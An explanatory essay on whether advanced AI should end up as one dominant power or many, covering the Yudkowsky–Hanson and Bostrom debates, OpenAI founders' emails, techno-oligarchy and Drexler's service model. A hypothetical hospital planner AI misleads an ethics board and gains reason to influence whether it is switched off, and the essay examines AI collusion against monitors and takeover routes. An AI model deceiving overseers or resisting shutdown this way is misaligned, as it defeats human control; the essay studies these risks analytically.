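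Hanson agreed that if that scenario was right and nobody could prevent all the other attempts, it would be sensible to try to be first, with an AI whose goals had been chosen very carefully. He told Yudkowsky that, given those assumptions, he might well join his coalition. But he found the speed very hard to believe, because it was out of line with every earlier growth trend and most AI researchers he had talked to did not expect it. The speed mattered because research teams are usually ahead of their rivals by much more than a week, so a jump that took only a week would be over before the next team arrived.

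A project that tried to take control would provoke a conflict and fail to win it if Hanson was right about speed, but if Yudkowsky was right, a well-meaning project that didn't try would leave somebody worse free to take control. One commenter suggested that they might both be right about different periods. There might be no dominant group for years after people learned to copy human minds onto computers, and then one might emerge just before superintelligence, which would make a world with many powers a stage on the way to a singleton.

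### Bostrom on one power and many

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered both outcomes by comparing how long the takeoff from roughly human ability to superintelligence lasts with how far ahead the leading project is. If the leader is six months ahead and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader will finish before any other project begins. If the takeoff lasts ten years, many projects will be going through it at the same time, and none is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage unless it pulls ahead along the way.

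Most of the book is about how a single winner could go wrong. The first superintelligence might form a singleton and pursue goals that leave no room for humans, and its makers might not discover those goals until it was too late to change them. Someone who read only those chapters could easily conclude that the solution is to build several superintelligences.

Bostrom did not think so. In a chapter on multipolar outcomes, he argued that if companies could copy AI workers cheaply, wages could fall below what a human needs to live on. He compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, after tractors and cars took over their work. Humans, unlike horses, can own capital, so some of them might become very rich. But the harmful evolution he had warned of in 2005 would continue, and he thought it might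 eventually produce a brilliant economy with nobody conscious left to enjoy it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children.

He also doubted that a world with many powers would stay that way, because a later breakthrough or an enforced treaty could turn it into a singleton. Having several superintelligences also wouldn't solve the problem of controlling even one. If nobody solves that problem, people would face several uncontrollable machines instead of one, along with any conflicts among them.

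Bostrom cared less about the number of powers than about their goals. He wanted developers to commit to building superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and to collaborate so that they would have less reason to cut corners on safety. He also seriously considered Yudkowsky's idea of basing an AI's goals on humanity's extrapolated wishes. A singleton with those goals would have been among the outcomes he hoped for.

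### The OpenAI founders' emails

Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both read *Superintelligence* by the time they founded OpenAI in 2015 with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. After Musk sued, some of the founders' private emails became public as exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*, and OpenAI published more on its website in March and December 2024. Each side had reasons to choose messages that helped it, so the published emails are a selective record, but they do show what the founders told each other before the lawsuit.

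In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". In the same email he proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world, with five people deciding what that meant when it wasn't obvious. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, and Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

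So the plan was to give everyone access to the AI while five people kept control of it. The founders also did not plan to share how to build it indefinitely. In January 2016, after someone had warned Musk that publishing everything could be dangerous, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said that everyone should benefit from the results but that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk agreed.

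Musk came closest to rejecting a singleton outright in February 2016, when he told Brockman that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was describing a competitor, in an email about how much to pay researchers whom both laboratories wanted to hire, and he gave no evidence that anyone at DeepMind thought that way. The email is much better evidence of his fears than of DeepMind's plans. Two months later, in a reply he drafted for a journalist, he said that people should make sure AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

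Brockman explained the reasoning behind this in March 2016, while preparing for a magazine's fact-checker. If there were many agents of about equal capability, he wrote, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". He added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers. In his argument about the deck of cards, Yudkowsky expected nearly the reverse, that an aggressor would get past the other AIs. Brockman's hope depends on the AIs staying roughly equal, and on defenders being able to stop an attack before it does irreparable damage.

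The founders soon applied their fear of dictatorship to their own organisation. In 2017 they were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it. That September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed to make the future good and to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, and that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

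In the same email they also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk responded that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a non-profit. He left its board in 2018.

Both sides in the lawsuit have put this email forward. The court exhibit and OpenAI's published version differ slightly in a sentence about a non-solicitation agreement, but this doesn't affect the passage about dictatorship. The writers had a personal interest in opposing Musk's control, which would have reduced their own influence. But they argued from the principle that nobody should be in a position where everything depends on that person choosing not to rule badly, and they didn't claim that Musk would rule badly.

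The principle also counts against OpenAI, which intended to build the first general AI and so was trying to reach the position it didn't trust DeepMind to hold. A better board would have removed only part of the danger. The email doesn't show what Sutskever and Brockman would have thought of a singleton that no person controlled, such as the one Yudkowsky described in 2004.

| Writer | Year | What they wanted to avoid | What they wanted instead |
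|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | Aggressive AIs, and private domains where owners could torture people | One Friendly AI underlying all of human space, if it judged this best |
| Yudkowsky | 2004 | Programmers deciding humanity's future, on purpose or by mistake | One powerful AI acting on humanity's considered wishes, which people could replace |
| Yudkowsky | 2008 | Endless deterrence and a race for resources | A benevolent singleton, or at least some rules that hold everywhere |
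| Hanson | 2008 | A total war over who controls AI | Projects that do not set out to take over the world |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Superintelligence with the wrong goals, whether one or many | Superintelligence that serves all of humanity |
| Altman | 2015 | Google building general AI first | OpenAI building it first, for individual empowerment |
| Musk | 2016 | "One mind" at DeepMind ruling the world | Widely distributed power |
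| Brockman | 2016 | One bad actor dominating everyone | Many AIs of about equal capability |
| Sutskever and Brockman | 2017 | Any structure that would let Musk become a dictator | A different structure, which they did not specify |

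## Why is broad distribution proposed as the cure for techno-oligarchy?

OpenAI's founders wanted many AIs of about equal capability because they feared what someone might do with the only powerful one. Some people have always been far richer and better armed than others, but most of them could not ignore everyone else, partly because they needed other people's work. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. People whose work matters to the powerful can ask for something in return or refuse to help.

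### How AI could lead to oligarchy

The argument starts with AI that can do most jobs as well as people and more cheaply. Employers would then pay for AI instead of wages, and more of the economy's income would go to whoever owns the AI. Earlier machines also replaced workers, but the economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that they mostly took over manual tasks and left people to specialise in thinking. If AI takes over thinking as well, he suggests, there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder".

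Workers would then lose their bargaining power. A strike hurts a factory owner by stopping production, but it may have little effect if AI and robots run the factory. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after people, since healthy and educated citizens pay more tax. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays about this problem, takes its name from the "resource curse", in which rulers who live off oil revenue neglect their people because they don't need them to be productive.

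A basic income could solve this only as long as somebody kept paying it. Carvalho argues that rich countries built their welfare states to stave off revolution. An elite that neither needed the public nor feared it would have no selfish reason to support a basic income, so everyone else would depend on its goodwill.

The people who control AI would gain the power that others lost. They could carry out enormous projects without persuading thousands of employees that the projects were acceptable. Companies already use some models before they release them, so their own AI workforce might be better than anyone else's, and recursive self-improvement could widen the gap. Carvalho imagines AI companies punishing a country by cutting it off from systems that its economy relies on. He compares this to a national strike, though the power to strike would now belong to the companies that had replaced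 the workers.

Hadshar illustrates how this could become political power with a fictional company called Apex AI. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes in the United States. The president tries to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power used for American AI. But a government council whose AI systems all come from Apex produces economic models that predict a collapse if the merger fails. Citizens' own AI advisers, mostly cheaper versions of the two companies' models, also argue for the merger. Everyone in this story has access to AI, but that doesn't protect them because they don't control it.

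The argument's weakest step seems to be the claim that people who lose their bargaining power would also lose their political rights. Rich democracies pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, because pensioners can vote. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But if loyal AI systems replaced officials and soldiers, nobody would be left to refuse an order to cancel elections.

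In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The experts ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe, and gave it a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did lasting authoritarian rule, so the figure is weak evidence of how likely a permanent oligarchy is. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5% chance, which suggests they were worried about AI in general.

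Some people accept that concentrated power is dangerous but think concentrating AI would reduce other dangers. Hadshar considers this objection at length. A company with no competitors would be under less pressure to neglect safety, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers.

She replies that regulation, coordination and better safety techniques could reduce these risks without a dictator. She also thinks the struggle to become the only developer could itself make everyone more reckless. Some precautions help with both problems. For example, an audit of an AI's actual goals could reveal that it is secretly loyal to its maker or loyal to nobody.

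Hadshar concludes that it is unclear whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks overall. Her replies are good reasons to oppose an oligarchy, but they don't show that distribution is safe. Unlike an audit, distribution might give someone a dangerous capability. She partly accepts this, since she would share the best AI widely only when that is safe. Otherwise, she would share it with several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors.

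### Why spreading AI might prevent it

If AI would give its controllers power over everybody else, an obvious remedy is to give everybody else AI too. People could use it to protect their own interests and to watch others. Anyone who tried to take over would face millions of opponents with similar abilities. People could also earn money with AI, which would give governments a reason to keep caring about them.

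Broad distribution can prevent techno-oligarchy only if people's AIs are comparable, and sharing a model may not be enough to make them so. If everyone may use the same model, but an ordinary person can afford to run one copy and a company can run ten million, the company still has far more power.

OpenAI publicly proposed this remedy when it launched in December 2015. It said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and should be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible (OpenAI, 2015). *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) and the press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) both give the original wording as "as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". The omission matters because the original wording left OpenAI free to hold back anything it thought too dangerous.

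At first OpenAI meant to spread the ability to build AI as well as access to it. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes at length an interview in which Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, and that people who adapted it would not have to share their versions. Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way.

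Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch statement was to attract top talent (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). The founders may still have believed what they wrote, but recruiting gave them another reason to promise openness.

Over the next few years, OpenAI narrowed what it promised to distribute. In an interview with Altman (2016), *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, Musk called for the "democratization" of AI to keep a small group from controlling it, but he proposed only to make the technology widely available, as if access would bring control. By the time OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, it promised on its mission page to distribute only the benefits of AGI, which need not include any power over it.

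Cost was another obstacle. OpenAI found in 2017 that it would need far more computing power than it had expected, and Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. Very few organisations could spend that much, even if OpenAI published all its code. In 2023, Musk complained that the company had become closed, profit-seeking and "effectively controlled by Microsoft" (Fortune, 2023).

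The Intelligence Curse has a more detailed plan for spreading the ability to build and modify AI. It recommends open-weight models that small businesses can adapt with their own knowledge, training runs that decentralised groups carry out jointly, and eventually a powerful AI chip in every home. It also proposes distributing control by having each AI serve its user's values instead of a company's. Each person's AI would earn them income, which the state would tax.

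The plan is to make people owners of AI before AI outcompetes them and their labour loses its value. But an owner is in a weaker position than a worker, because a government that mistreats its workers may lose their work, while it could confiscate a person's AI and keep it running. To guard against this, each AI would rely on its user's judgement, taste and unwritten knowledge. That would protect people for as long as the AI did worse without them, which may not be very long.

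The technologist and writer Naam divides the possibilities into a Singleton world, where the most trustworthy people build one extremely powerful AI, and a Plural world, with many different models and access to powerful AI for almost everyone. He argues that plural societies have done the most for people's freedom and welfare, and that anyone who wants a singleton should have to give extremely strong evidence for it.

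He mainly proposes broad access to AI, although a world with many models would also need many builders. The history he cites is good evidence against giving one person or group all the power, but weaker evidence for giving everyone powerful AI, because the successful plural societies had governments that restricted the most dangerous weapons. A commenter on his essay made a similar point by imagining a world with a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

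Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by Boaz Barak, is more concerned with control. Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues that no party, not even a well-meaning AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He compares today's large AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which hobbyists hoped to replace with small, cheap machines that would free people from large organisations. The personal computer partly fulfilled that hope.

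Barak admits that AI is moving toward concentration, because developers improve it by using ever more computing power, data and electricity. He thinks people and legislators can still choose to keep power divided, as American checks and balances do, but he doesn't say what the equivalent for AI would be. He also warns that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedom, so he doesn't want safety to become an excuse for central control.

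"Democratising AI" can also mean putting one powerful AI under democratic control, rather than giving AI to many people. A democratic government might control the AI, or everyone might vote on what it should do. If it obeyed the world's voters and nobody could resist it, it would be a democratic singleton. Members of an unpopular minority can use their own AIs to defend themselves, but the majority can overrule them if all they have is a vote.

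Giving everyone their own AI would avoid techno-oligarchy, but whoever builds the AIs first has to be willing to hand them over. Some supporters of distribution would therefore give everyone the current AI and make each new model only slightly better, so that a developer who kept one to itself could not defeat everyone else's older AIs combined. This would fail if anyone secretly made a much larger improvement, so somebody would have to watch all the developers and be able to stop them.

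### Would openness help the most careless developer?

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published one of the first detailed objections to its plan. He asked readers to imagine people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. To prevent this, they invent a bomb that anyone can make from a Model T engine, and send the instructions to every household. If someone builds it slightly wrong, it destroys half the planet. Distributing the bomb prevents a monopoly but kills everyone within a week.

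Alexander then imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't test his. Dr. Amoral is faster, so Dr. Good needs a head start. If she publishes her research, he can download it and finish while she is still testing. Altman's reply to Levy doesn't address this problem, because it assumes people can control their AIs, and Alexander was worried about an AI that nobody could control.

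His argument assumes that AI is hard to control and that it improves very suddenly. In his example, an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond any human in about a month. AI has improved more gradually since 2015, and people have used and tested many systems along the way. This weakens his case, although recursive self-improvement could still cause a sudden jump later.

Alexander also doubted that the danger OpenAI wanted to prevent was serious enough to justify the risk. If AI improves slowly, he argued, a dominant company will face competitors, as Microsoft did, and a government can break it up if it gets too strong. If AI improves so fast that a company can overpower the US military before anyone responds, that is a hard takeoff, in which OpenAI's plan makes little sense.

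This overlooks slower ways of gaining power. A government may not want to break up a company that pays much of its tax revenue and runs its defences. Carvalho describes governments exempting AI companies from ordinary rules to compete with rival states, then making those companies part of the security state. The officials who were supposed to restrain the oligarchs would then be among them.

Someone sent Alexander's essay to Musk, and it seems to have influenced OpenAI. In his January 2016 reply, which Willison (2024) posted in fuller form, Sutskever accepted that if a sudden takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware. This was his reason for OpenAI to become less open later. He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term because it would help with recruitment.

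### How openness could prevent a monopoly and worsen the race

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examined the question more thoroughly. By openness he mostly meant publishing source code and scientific ideas, which would distribute part of the ability to build AI. If all developers have the same algorithms, they can differ only in things like computing power and data. More of them will then be close to the front, and none is likely to get far enough ahead to keep the benefits of AI for itself.

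For the same reason, none of the developers can slow down without risking being overtaken. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and still be first, but a developer with a one-month lead has to skip it or let somebody else win. The same problem arises if safety measures make an AI run a hundred times slower. Openness reduces the lead that might let a developer dominate the world, but that lead would also give the developer time to be careful.

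Bostrom thought that openness might also affect who won. If everyone has the same algorithms, power goes to those with the most computers, who will often be existing governments and rich companies. He thought computing power was fairly widely spread, and that a small group was more likely to make a decisive discovery than to acquire most of the world's computers. But openness would still favour people who are already powerful, which conflicts with the aim of preventing oligarchy.

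Openness could make a small group more likely to take over in one case, where the world already has enough computing power for superintelligence and lacks only a final idea. Secret research gives a large group a disproportionate advantage, because each group has to discover everything for itself, but if research is open, anyone might supply that idea.

In a made-up example, one laboratory with 100 researchers competes against 100 lone inventors. If a group's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its size, the laboratory wins 99% of the time. If the chance is proportional to size, the laboratory wins half the time, and one of the inventors wins the other half.

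Bostrom had already argued in *Superintelligence* that having many AIs wouldn't solve the problem of controlling them. He noted that competition among many humans did little to help the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Openness could make the control problem worse, because AIs built on the same published code might share the same flaw.

He objected mainly to sharing the means of building advanced AI. He favoured sharing safety techniques, and he wanted outsiders to be able to supervise a project's plans and goals, which would give them a little control without helping anyone build a rival system. He also saw that a firm promise to share could make the race less intense, because developers who expect to benefit even if they lose have less reason to hurry.

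A developer might try to get the advantages of both openness and secrecy by being open early and becoming secretive when AI gets dangerous. Bostrom pointed out that this would remove one of the main reasons for being open, since a promise the developer can withdraw doesn't protect anyone from a later monopoly. Sutskever's email had described almost exactly this plan a year earlier.

### The argument that distribution leads to a singleton

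Bostrom concluded that openness would probably make a singleton less likely, and he thought this might be catastrophic, because a divided world might be unable to prevent the use of some terrible weapon. The worry that distribution could produce a singleton therefore has to explain why a world that begins with many powerful AIs would not keep them separate. Put together from the work of several writers, the argument runs as follows:

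1. **Oligarchy is a danger.** If AI replaces the work and cooperation that the powerful now need, the few people who control the best AI could come to rule everyone else. Hadshar, Carvalho and The Intelligence Curse all argue for some version of this.
2. **Distribution is the remedy.** If many people have comparable AI, they can protect their own interests and stop anyone from taking over. OpenAI's founders argued for this in 2015, and Naam and Barak have since defended similar ideas.
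3. **Workable distribution needs shared systems or shared enforcement.** Most people cannot build advanced AI, so they would have to use a common service or copies of the same few models. Somebody would also have to stop people from using their AI to attack others, or from secretly building a much stronger one. Bostrom doubted that a balance among competing AIs would last without a state powerful enough to regulate them.
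4. **Either of these could become a singleton.** A provider that everyone depended on, a set of AIs that acted together, or an enforcer that nobody could resist might gain both of the powers in Bostrom's definition.
5. **So an attempt to prevent techno-oligarchy by distributing AI could end in a singleton.**

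## Can a comprehensive set of AI services remain a set of tools?

If most people cannot build advanced AI, they will have to use systems that others build and run. Drexler's 2019 model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), is the most detailed argument that such systems could do almost any task for anyone without one of them taking charge. The argument holds up well as long as people decide what each service does next. But AI can also choose the next step, and AI companies now sell products that do this.

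### What makes something a service

In 2019 most people who wrote about superintelligence imagined one machine pursuing its own goals. Drexler thought they had modelled it on the only intelligent beings they knew, and he looked instead at what AI developers were making, such as systems for translation, image recognition and search. In a 2018 talk, he had described these systems as doing something that somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

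A translation program, for example, stops once it has returned its page of English. More money or a longer running time wouldn't help, because neither would improve the page. Improving the program doesn't loosen these limits. Drexler compared this to building a racing car, which gets worse at carrying passengers as engineers make it faster. If developers reward a system for speed and accuracy at one task and penalise wasted computing, they will remove whatever doesn't help with that task. Drexler wrote that such systems would have no spare time to think about taking over the world.

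This protection depends on the task being narrow. A lot of scheming would help an AI maximise a company's profits over the next ten years, and better engineering would only make the scheming more effective. Drexler agreed that autonomous corporations with no limits on how they sought profit could be enormously risky.

He also distinguished learning from competence. People learn on the job, but a very capable AI need not keep changing as it works. A developer can train a system, test it, and release a version that stays the same. Similarly, a brilliant engineer who took a drug that stopped her from forming new memories could still solve hard problems.

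### Improvement without a machine that improves itself

A fixed set of services would not amount to general intelligence, because people keep thinking of new things to ask for. Drexler answered that building new services can be a service too. Suppose a city wants an AI that inspects bridges. One system asks the engineers what they need, and others propose designs, train a candidate, look for faults in it, and monitor it after release. Together they produce a bridge inspector that can't build AIs, and none of them has to change itself.

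The same approach can speed up AI research. If AI can eventually do every task that people do, that includes every task in AI research. Each task that developers automate helps them automate the next. Drexler told his audience that by 2018, programs were already better than human designers at putting together some kinds of neural network. Recursive self-improvement could happen one task at a time, much as factories use machine tools to make better ones.

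The model does include agents. A self-driving car is one, since it has to plan and make decisions, but its goal ends when the passenger gets out. Drexler saw agents like this as useful products of an AI industry, but he thought the industry didn't need an agent to run it.

Self-driving cars also show why a few developers might do the learning for everyone. If a million cars send their experience to one developer, it collects experience a million times faster than it could from a single car, and the training cost per car is a millionth as much. Drexler expected pooled learning to win out over machines that learn alone. He also accepted that AI development could become strongly centralised if one group's private research tools pulled it far ahead. CAIS therefore describes how AIs divide the work, and one company could still own all of them.

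### Would anyone need an agent in charge?

Drexler thought the practical case for building an all-purpose, self-improving agent was surprisingly weak. If developers knew how to build one, they could use the same techniques to build services that did the same things. Putting everything in one agent wouldn't save them any work, because the agent would still need vision, planning and chemistry. It would also make those parts hard to inspect or replace. With separate services, a customer can have one company's AI check another's.

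Drexler agreed that competition would force people to hand over decisions to AI where speed matters most. A person can't aim a defensive missile in time, and a trading firm that waits for human approval will lose money to one that doesn't. But he thought this applied much less to strategy. The United States spent decades planning its nuclear strategy, even though the plan allows for an immediate counterstrike. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose one by gut feeling.

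In his talk, Drexler imagined a commander who asks an AI for plans with different effects on the enemy, civilians, and international opinion. The commander chooses among the plans, so the AI doesn't have to guess how much each effect matters to the commander. Drexler expected the people at the top to insist on making these choices themselves because they would not want to give up their power.

He is probably right about them. But a chief executive who wants to keep her own job may be happy to automate the jobs of the managers below her. An organisation could then have one person at the top choosing from options that AI has drawn up, with AI making every other decision. Drawing up the options would give the AI a lot of influence over that person's choice. Drexler argued that developers could train an AI adviser to predict the results of following its advice, without rewarding it for persuading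 anyone to follow it. He also warned that competition might favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

### Could the services join up?

The services might start to act as a single agent even if nobody built one to run everything. Many people who discussed AI safety assumed that any group of advanced AIs would do this, but Drexler thought the case for this was "extraordinarily weak". A group of agents with different goals doesn't automatically have a goal of its own, just as two companies suing each other don't. A customer who distrusts one service can also ask a competing one, which would be pointless if both were parts of the same agent.

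He suggested designing systems to make secret cooperation difficult. Several AIs would propose answers to a question, and several others would look for mistakes, so that a single honest critic could expose a lie. The AIs would have different training and information, and no memory of earlier questions, so one couldn't overlook another's deception in return for a later favour.

Suppose each critic has an 80% chance of going along with a deception. If their choices are independent, the chance that all of them do so is about 33% for five critics and about 1% for twenty. This is why Drexler thought adding more untrustworthy AIs could make a system safer. But if the critics are copies of one model, they may all make the same choice, and the chance could stay close to 80% however many there are.

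Companies can choose whether to meet these conditions, and they may have reasons not to. Using one good model for every role is cheaper than developing several, and customers like an assistant that remembers them. Drexler showed that people could prevent collusion if they made the effort, but not that they will.

He was also less confident about the problem than his phrase suggests. He wrote that there is no clear boundary between agents and other systems, and that linked services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Humans evolved from much simpler ancestors without any plan. If customers keep the services that are hardest to give up, the surviving services may eventually behave as if they were trying to make people depend on them.

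### Treating one patient

Drexler discussed the example of an AI given the task of curing cancer. Other researchers had worried that it might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replied that it would not be sensible to develop this as a single task, because medical research involves many kinds of work by scientists, funders, reviewers, regulators and doctors, and the law already requires people to oversee much of it.

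A smaller version of the task makes it easier to see what would change if an agent took over. Suppose a woman has a rare tumour and her hospital wants to design a drug for it. With separate services, the work might go like this:

1. A diagnostic service reads her scans and the tumour's DNA, and lists the mutations that are probably driving it. Her doctor decides which one to target.
2. A design service proposes twenty molecules and estimates their benefits and side effects. A chemist picks three.
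3. Another company's service looks for ways in which those three could harm her. The hospital's ethics board approves one of them.
4. A laboratory service makes the drug and tests it on cells from the tumour. The patient and her doctor decide whether to go ahead.
5. A monitoring service reports changes in her blood, and the doctor adjusts the dose.

Each of these services might have more medical knowledge than any human, but none is assigned to cure the patient. If the ethics board rejects the drug, the design service does nothing, because its task ended when it returned the list.

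Now suppose the hospital adds a planner and tells it to get her into remission within three months. The planner calls the same five services, but it sets its own subgoals, such as getting a tissue sample by Friday. It books another laboratory if the first has a queue, and when a molecule fails, it sends the results back to the design service. It keeps notes on everything it has tried.

If the board rejects its proposal, the planner might look for a safer molecule, as the hospital would hope. But its notes might also show that the board approves more proposals when the side effects appear only on page nine. The planner might then mislead the board, even though nobody built it to, because getting the board's approval is now a step towards its goal.

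Goal-directed control begins when a system chooses its next step by how much that step will help bring about the final result. Making the services smarter doesn't introduce this control, and neither does connecting them, since a simple program could pass each result to the next service in a fixed order and stop if the board said no.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the next step | What carries over between steps | What happens if the board says no |
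|---|---|---|---|
| Separate services | The doctor, chemist, board and patient | Whatever those people pass on | Nothing, until a person proposes something else |
| Fixed program | Its programmers, in advance | The results so far | The program stops |
| Planner | The planner | Everything it has tried, including with the board | It looks for another way to reach remission |

The planner could still be a service in Drexler's sense, since it has one patient, a budget and three months. Those limits probably matter more for safety than whether people call it an agent. But the hospital would have a good reason to loosen them. A planner that remembered every patient would treat the next one better, so the hospital might keep it running and tell it to reduce cancer deaths across the city. That goal has no end point, and it gives the planner a reason to influence the hospital's budget, its staff,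 and whether anyone switches it off.

### Why tools might lose to agents

Three years before Drexler's report, the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would not be content with AIs that only give advice. His economic argument was that waiting for a human to approve every action slows an AI down, so people who let their AIs act will outcompete those who don't. He also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run, and which calculations deserve more computing power.

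The economic pressure to remove people from the process grows as AI gets faster. Suppose the treatment takes forty steps, and each step takes AI a day to do and a person another day to approve. The treatment then takes eighty days, or forty without human approval. If AI later does each step in an hour, the treatment takes about forty-two days with human approval and less than two without it, so approval accounts for nearly all the time.

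Drexler's distinction between strategy and tactics suggests a compromise in which people make only the four most important decisions. The treatment would then take less than six days. Most hospitals would accept that delay for the sake of safety, though a trading firm or an army under attack might not. But if the other thirty-six decisions depend on how the treatment is going, a planner will probably have to make them. People would then be in charge of an agent, which is a weaker safeguard than having no agent.

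Gwern's argument about intelligence is less of a problem for CAIS. A system can choose training data or run experiments on neural networks without having goals for the outside world, as Drexler's research services would. The argument is stronger when the AI has to learn by acting in the world, as it would if it ran a business.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler, raised a different doubt in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He argued that researchers will lean towards building agents even if another approach works as well, because people are used to thinking about individuals with goals. Drexler largely agreed about the outcome. He thought people didn't need to build AGI but wanted to so much that somebody probably would unless others actively prevented it. He also thought advanced services would make it easier to build.

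Society as a whole might get all the medicine, software and transport it wants from bounded services, but a person who wants to get rich without working would prefer an agent that can be told to make money. Drexler thought such money-maximisers were among the hardest cases. They might add very little to what society produces, but their owners would still want them.

### One general system or many narrow ones?

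Another objection is that separate services lose information whenever they hand work to each other. The diagnostic service might detect something odd about the patient's liver but leave it out of its report, which covers only the tumour. A system that handled the whole case could use that finding when it chose the drug.

Drexler's main reply was that specialisation works. A modern company employs chemists, accountants and salespeople because each can learn one job well, and most of what a chemist knows is no use to an accountant. He expected AI to follow the same pattern, with some services coordinating others. In his talk, he doubted that training one system to be good at everything was a coherent idea. He wondered what single reward could teach a system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot.

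Developers soon found a training task that covered at least the first two. A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including chemistry papers and ancient Greek. Further training and instructions make the model more useful, but it has already learned most of what it knows from predicting text. Drexler had expected broad ability to come from joining many narrow systems, but it came largely from training one model on almost everything.

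He accepted much of this when he returned to the subject in 2023. He wrote that language models significantly weakened his argument that an all-purpose agent would be harder to build than a set of services, though he did not think they settled the matter. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them.

But he pointed out that a general model can do narrow jobs. A company can use the same model to translate a contract and then to check software, giving it only what it needs for each job. The hospital could likewise use one model for all five of its services and still leave the decisions between them to people. Using a single general model makes it easy to add a planner but doesn't require one.

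### What AI companies have built since

The AI products of 2025 and 2026 match much of Drexler's model. Companies sell AI as a service and mostly improve it by training new versions and testing them before release, so the AI a customer uses doesn't rewrite itself while it works. AI has sped up AI research by taking over specific tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, which is how Drexler expected the loop of AI improving AI to start.

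AI systems depart most from the model in who directs the work. A chatbot that answers one question fits the model very well. When developers let the chatbot search the web or run code, it starts to choose which tools to use and in what order. A coding agent goes further, since it can read a whole project, change several files, run the tests, and try something else if they fail. These agents still mostly do bounded tasks, but people no longer choose each step.

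Some systems also have an orchestrator, an AI that divides up a job and gives the parts to other AIs. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one. A lead agent plans how to research a question, saves the plan to memory, and sends several subagents to search for different things at once. It then reads their results and decides whether more research is needed. Anthropic reported that the system did about 90% better than a single agent on its own research test, but processed about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat.

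This result partly supports Drexler, because a team of AIs with separate jobs did better than one AI working alone. But the system also closely resembles the hospital's planner, because its lead agent sets subgoals, calls on other agents and remembers its plan. The lead agent and its subagents were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model, so they lacked most of the diversity that Drexler relied on to prevent collusion. This lack of diversity hardly matters for searching the web, but it would matter a great deal if the subagents were supposed to catch the lead agent lying.

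OpenAI's dots also differ from CAIS in having no time limit, because an assistant that is always on never finishes its work. Users confirm each payment, which is the kind of human decision Drexler wanted to keep, but this step may not last if they get tired of it.

In 2023 Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent was more valuable or safer than a well-organised group of AIs with limited tasks. Some readers replied that war was the exception. They argued that an AI that sees every front at once could react faster and more consistently than a group of services that have to consult each other and their human commanders, and that a country that feared falling behind would have to automate as much as its enemy did. Another reader thought an army would rather have a swarm of cheap drones than the cleverest possible robot dog. Drexler had already made an exception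 for fast tactical decisions, so the remaining disagreement is about how much of a war depends on them.

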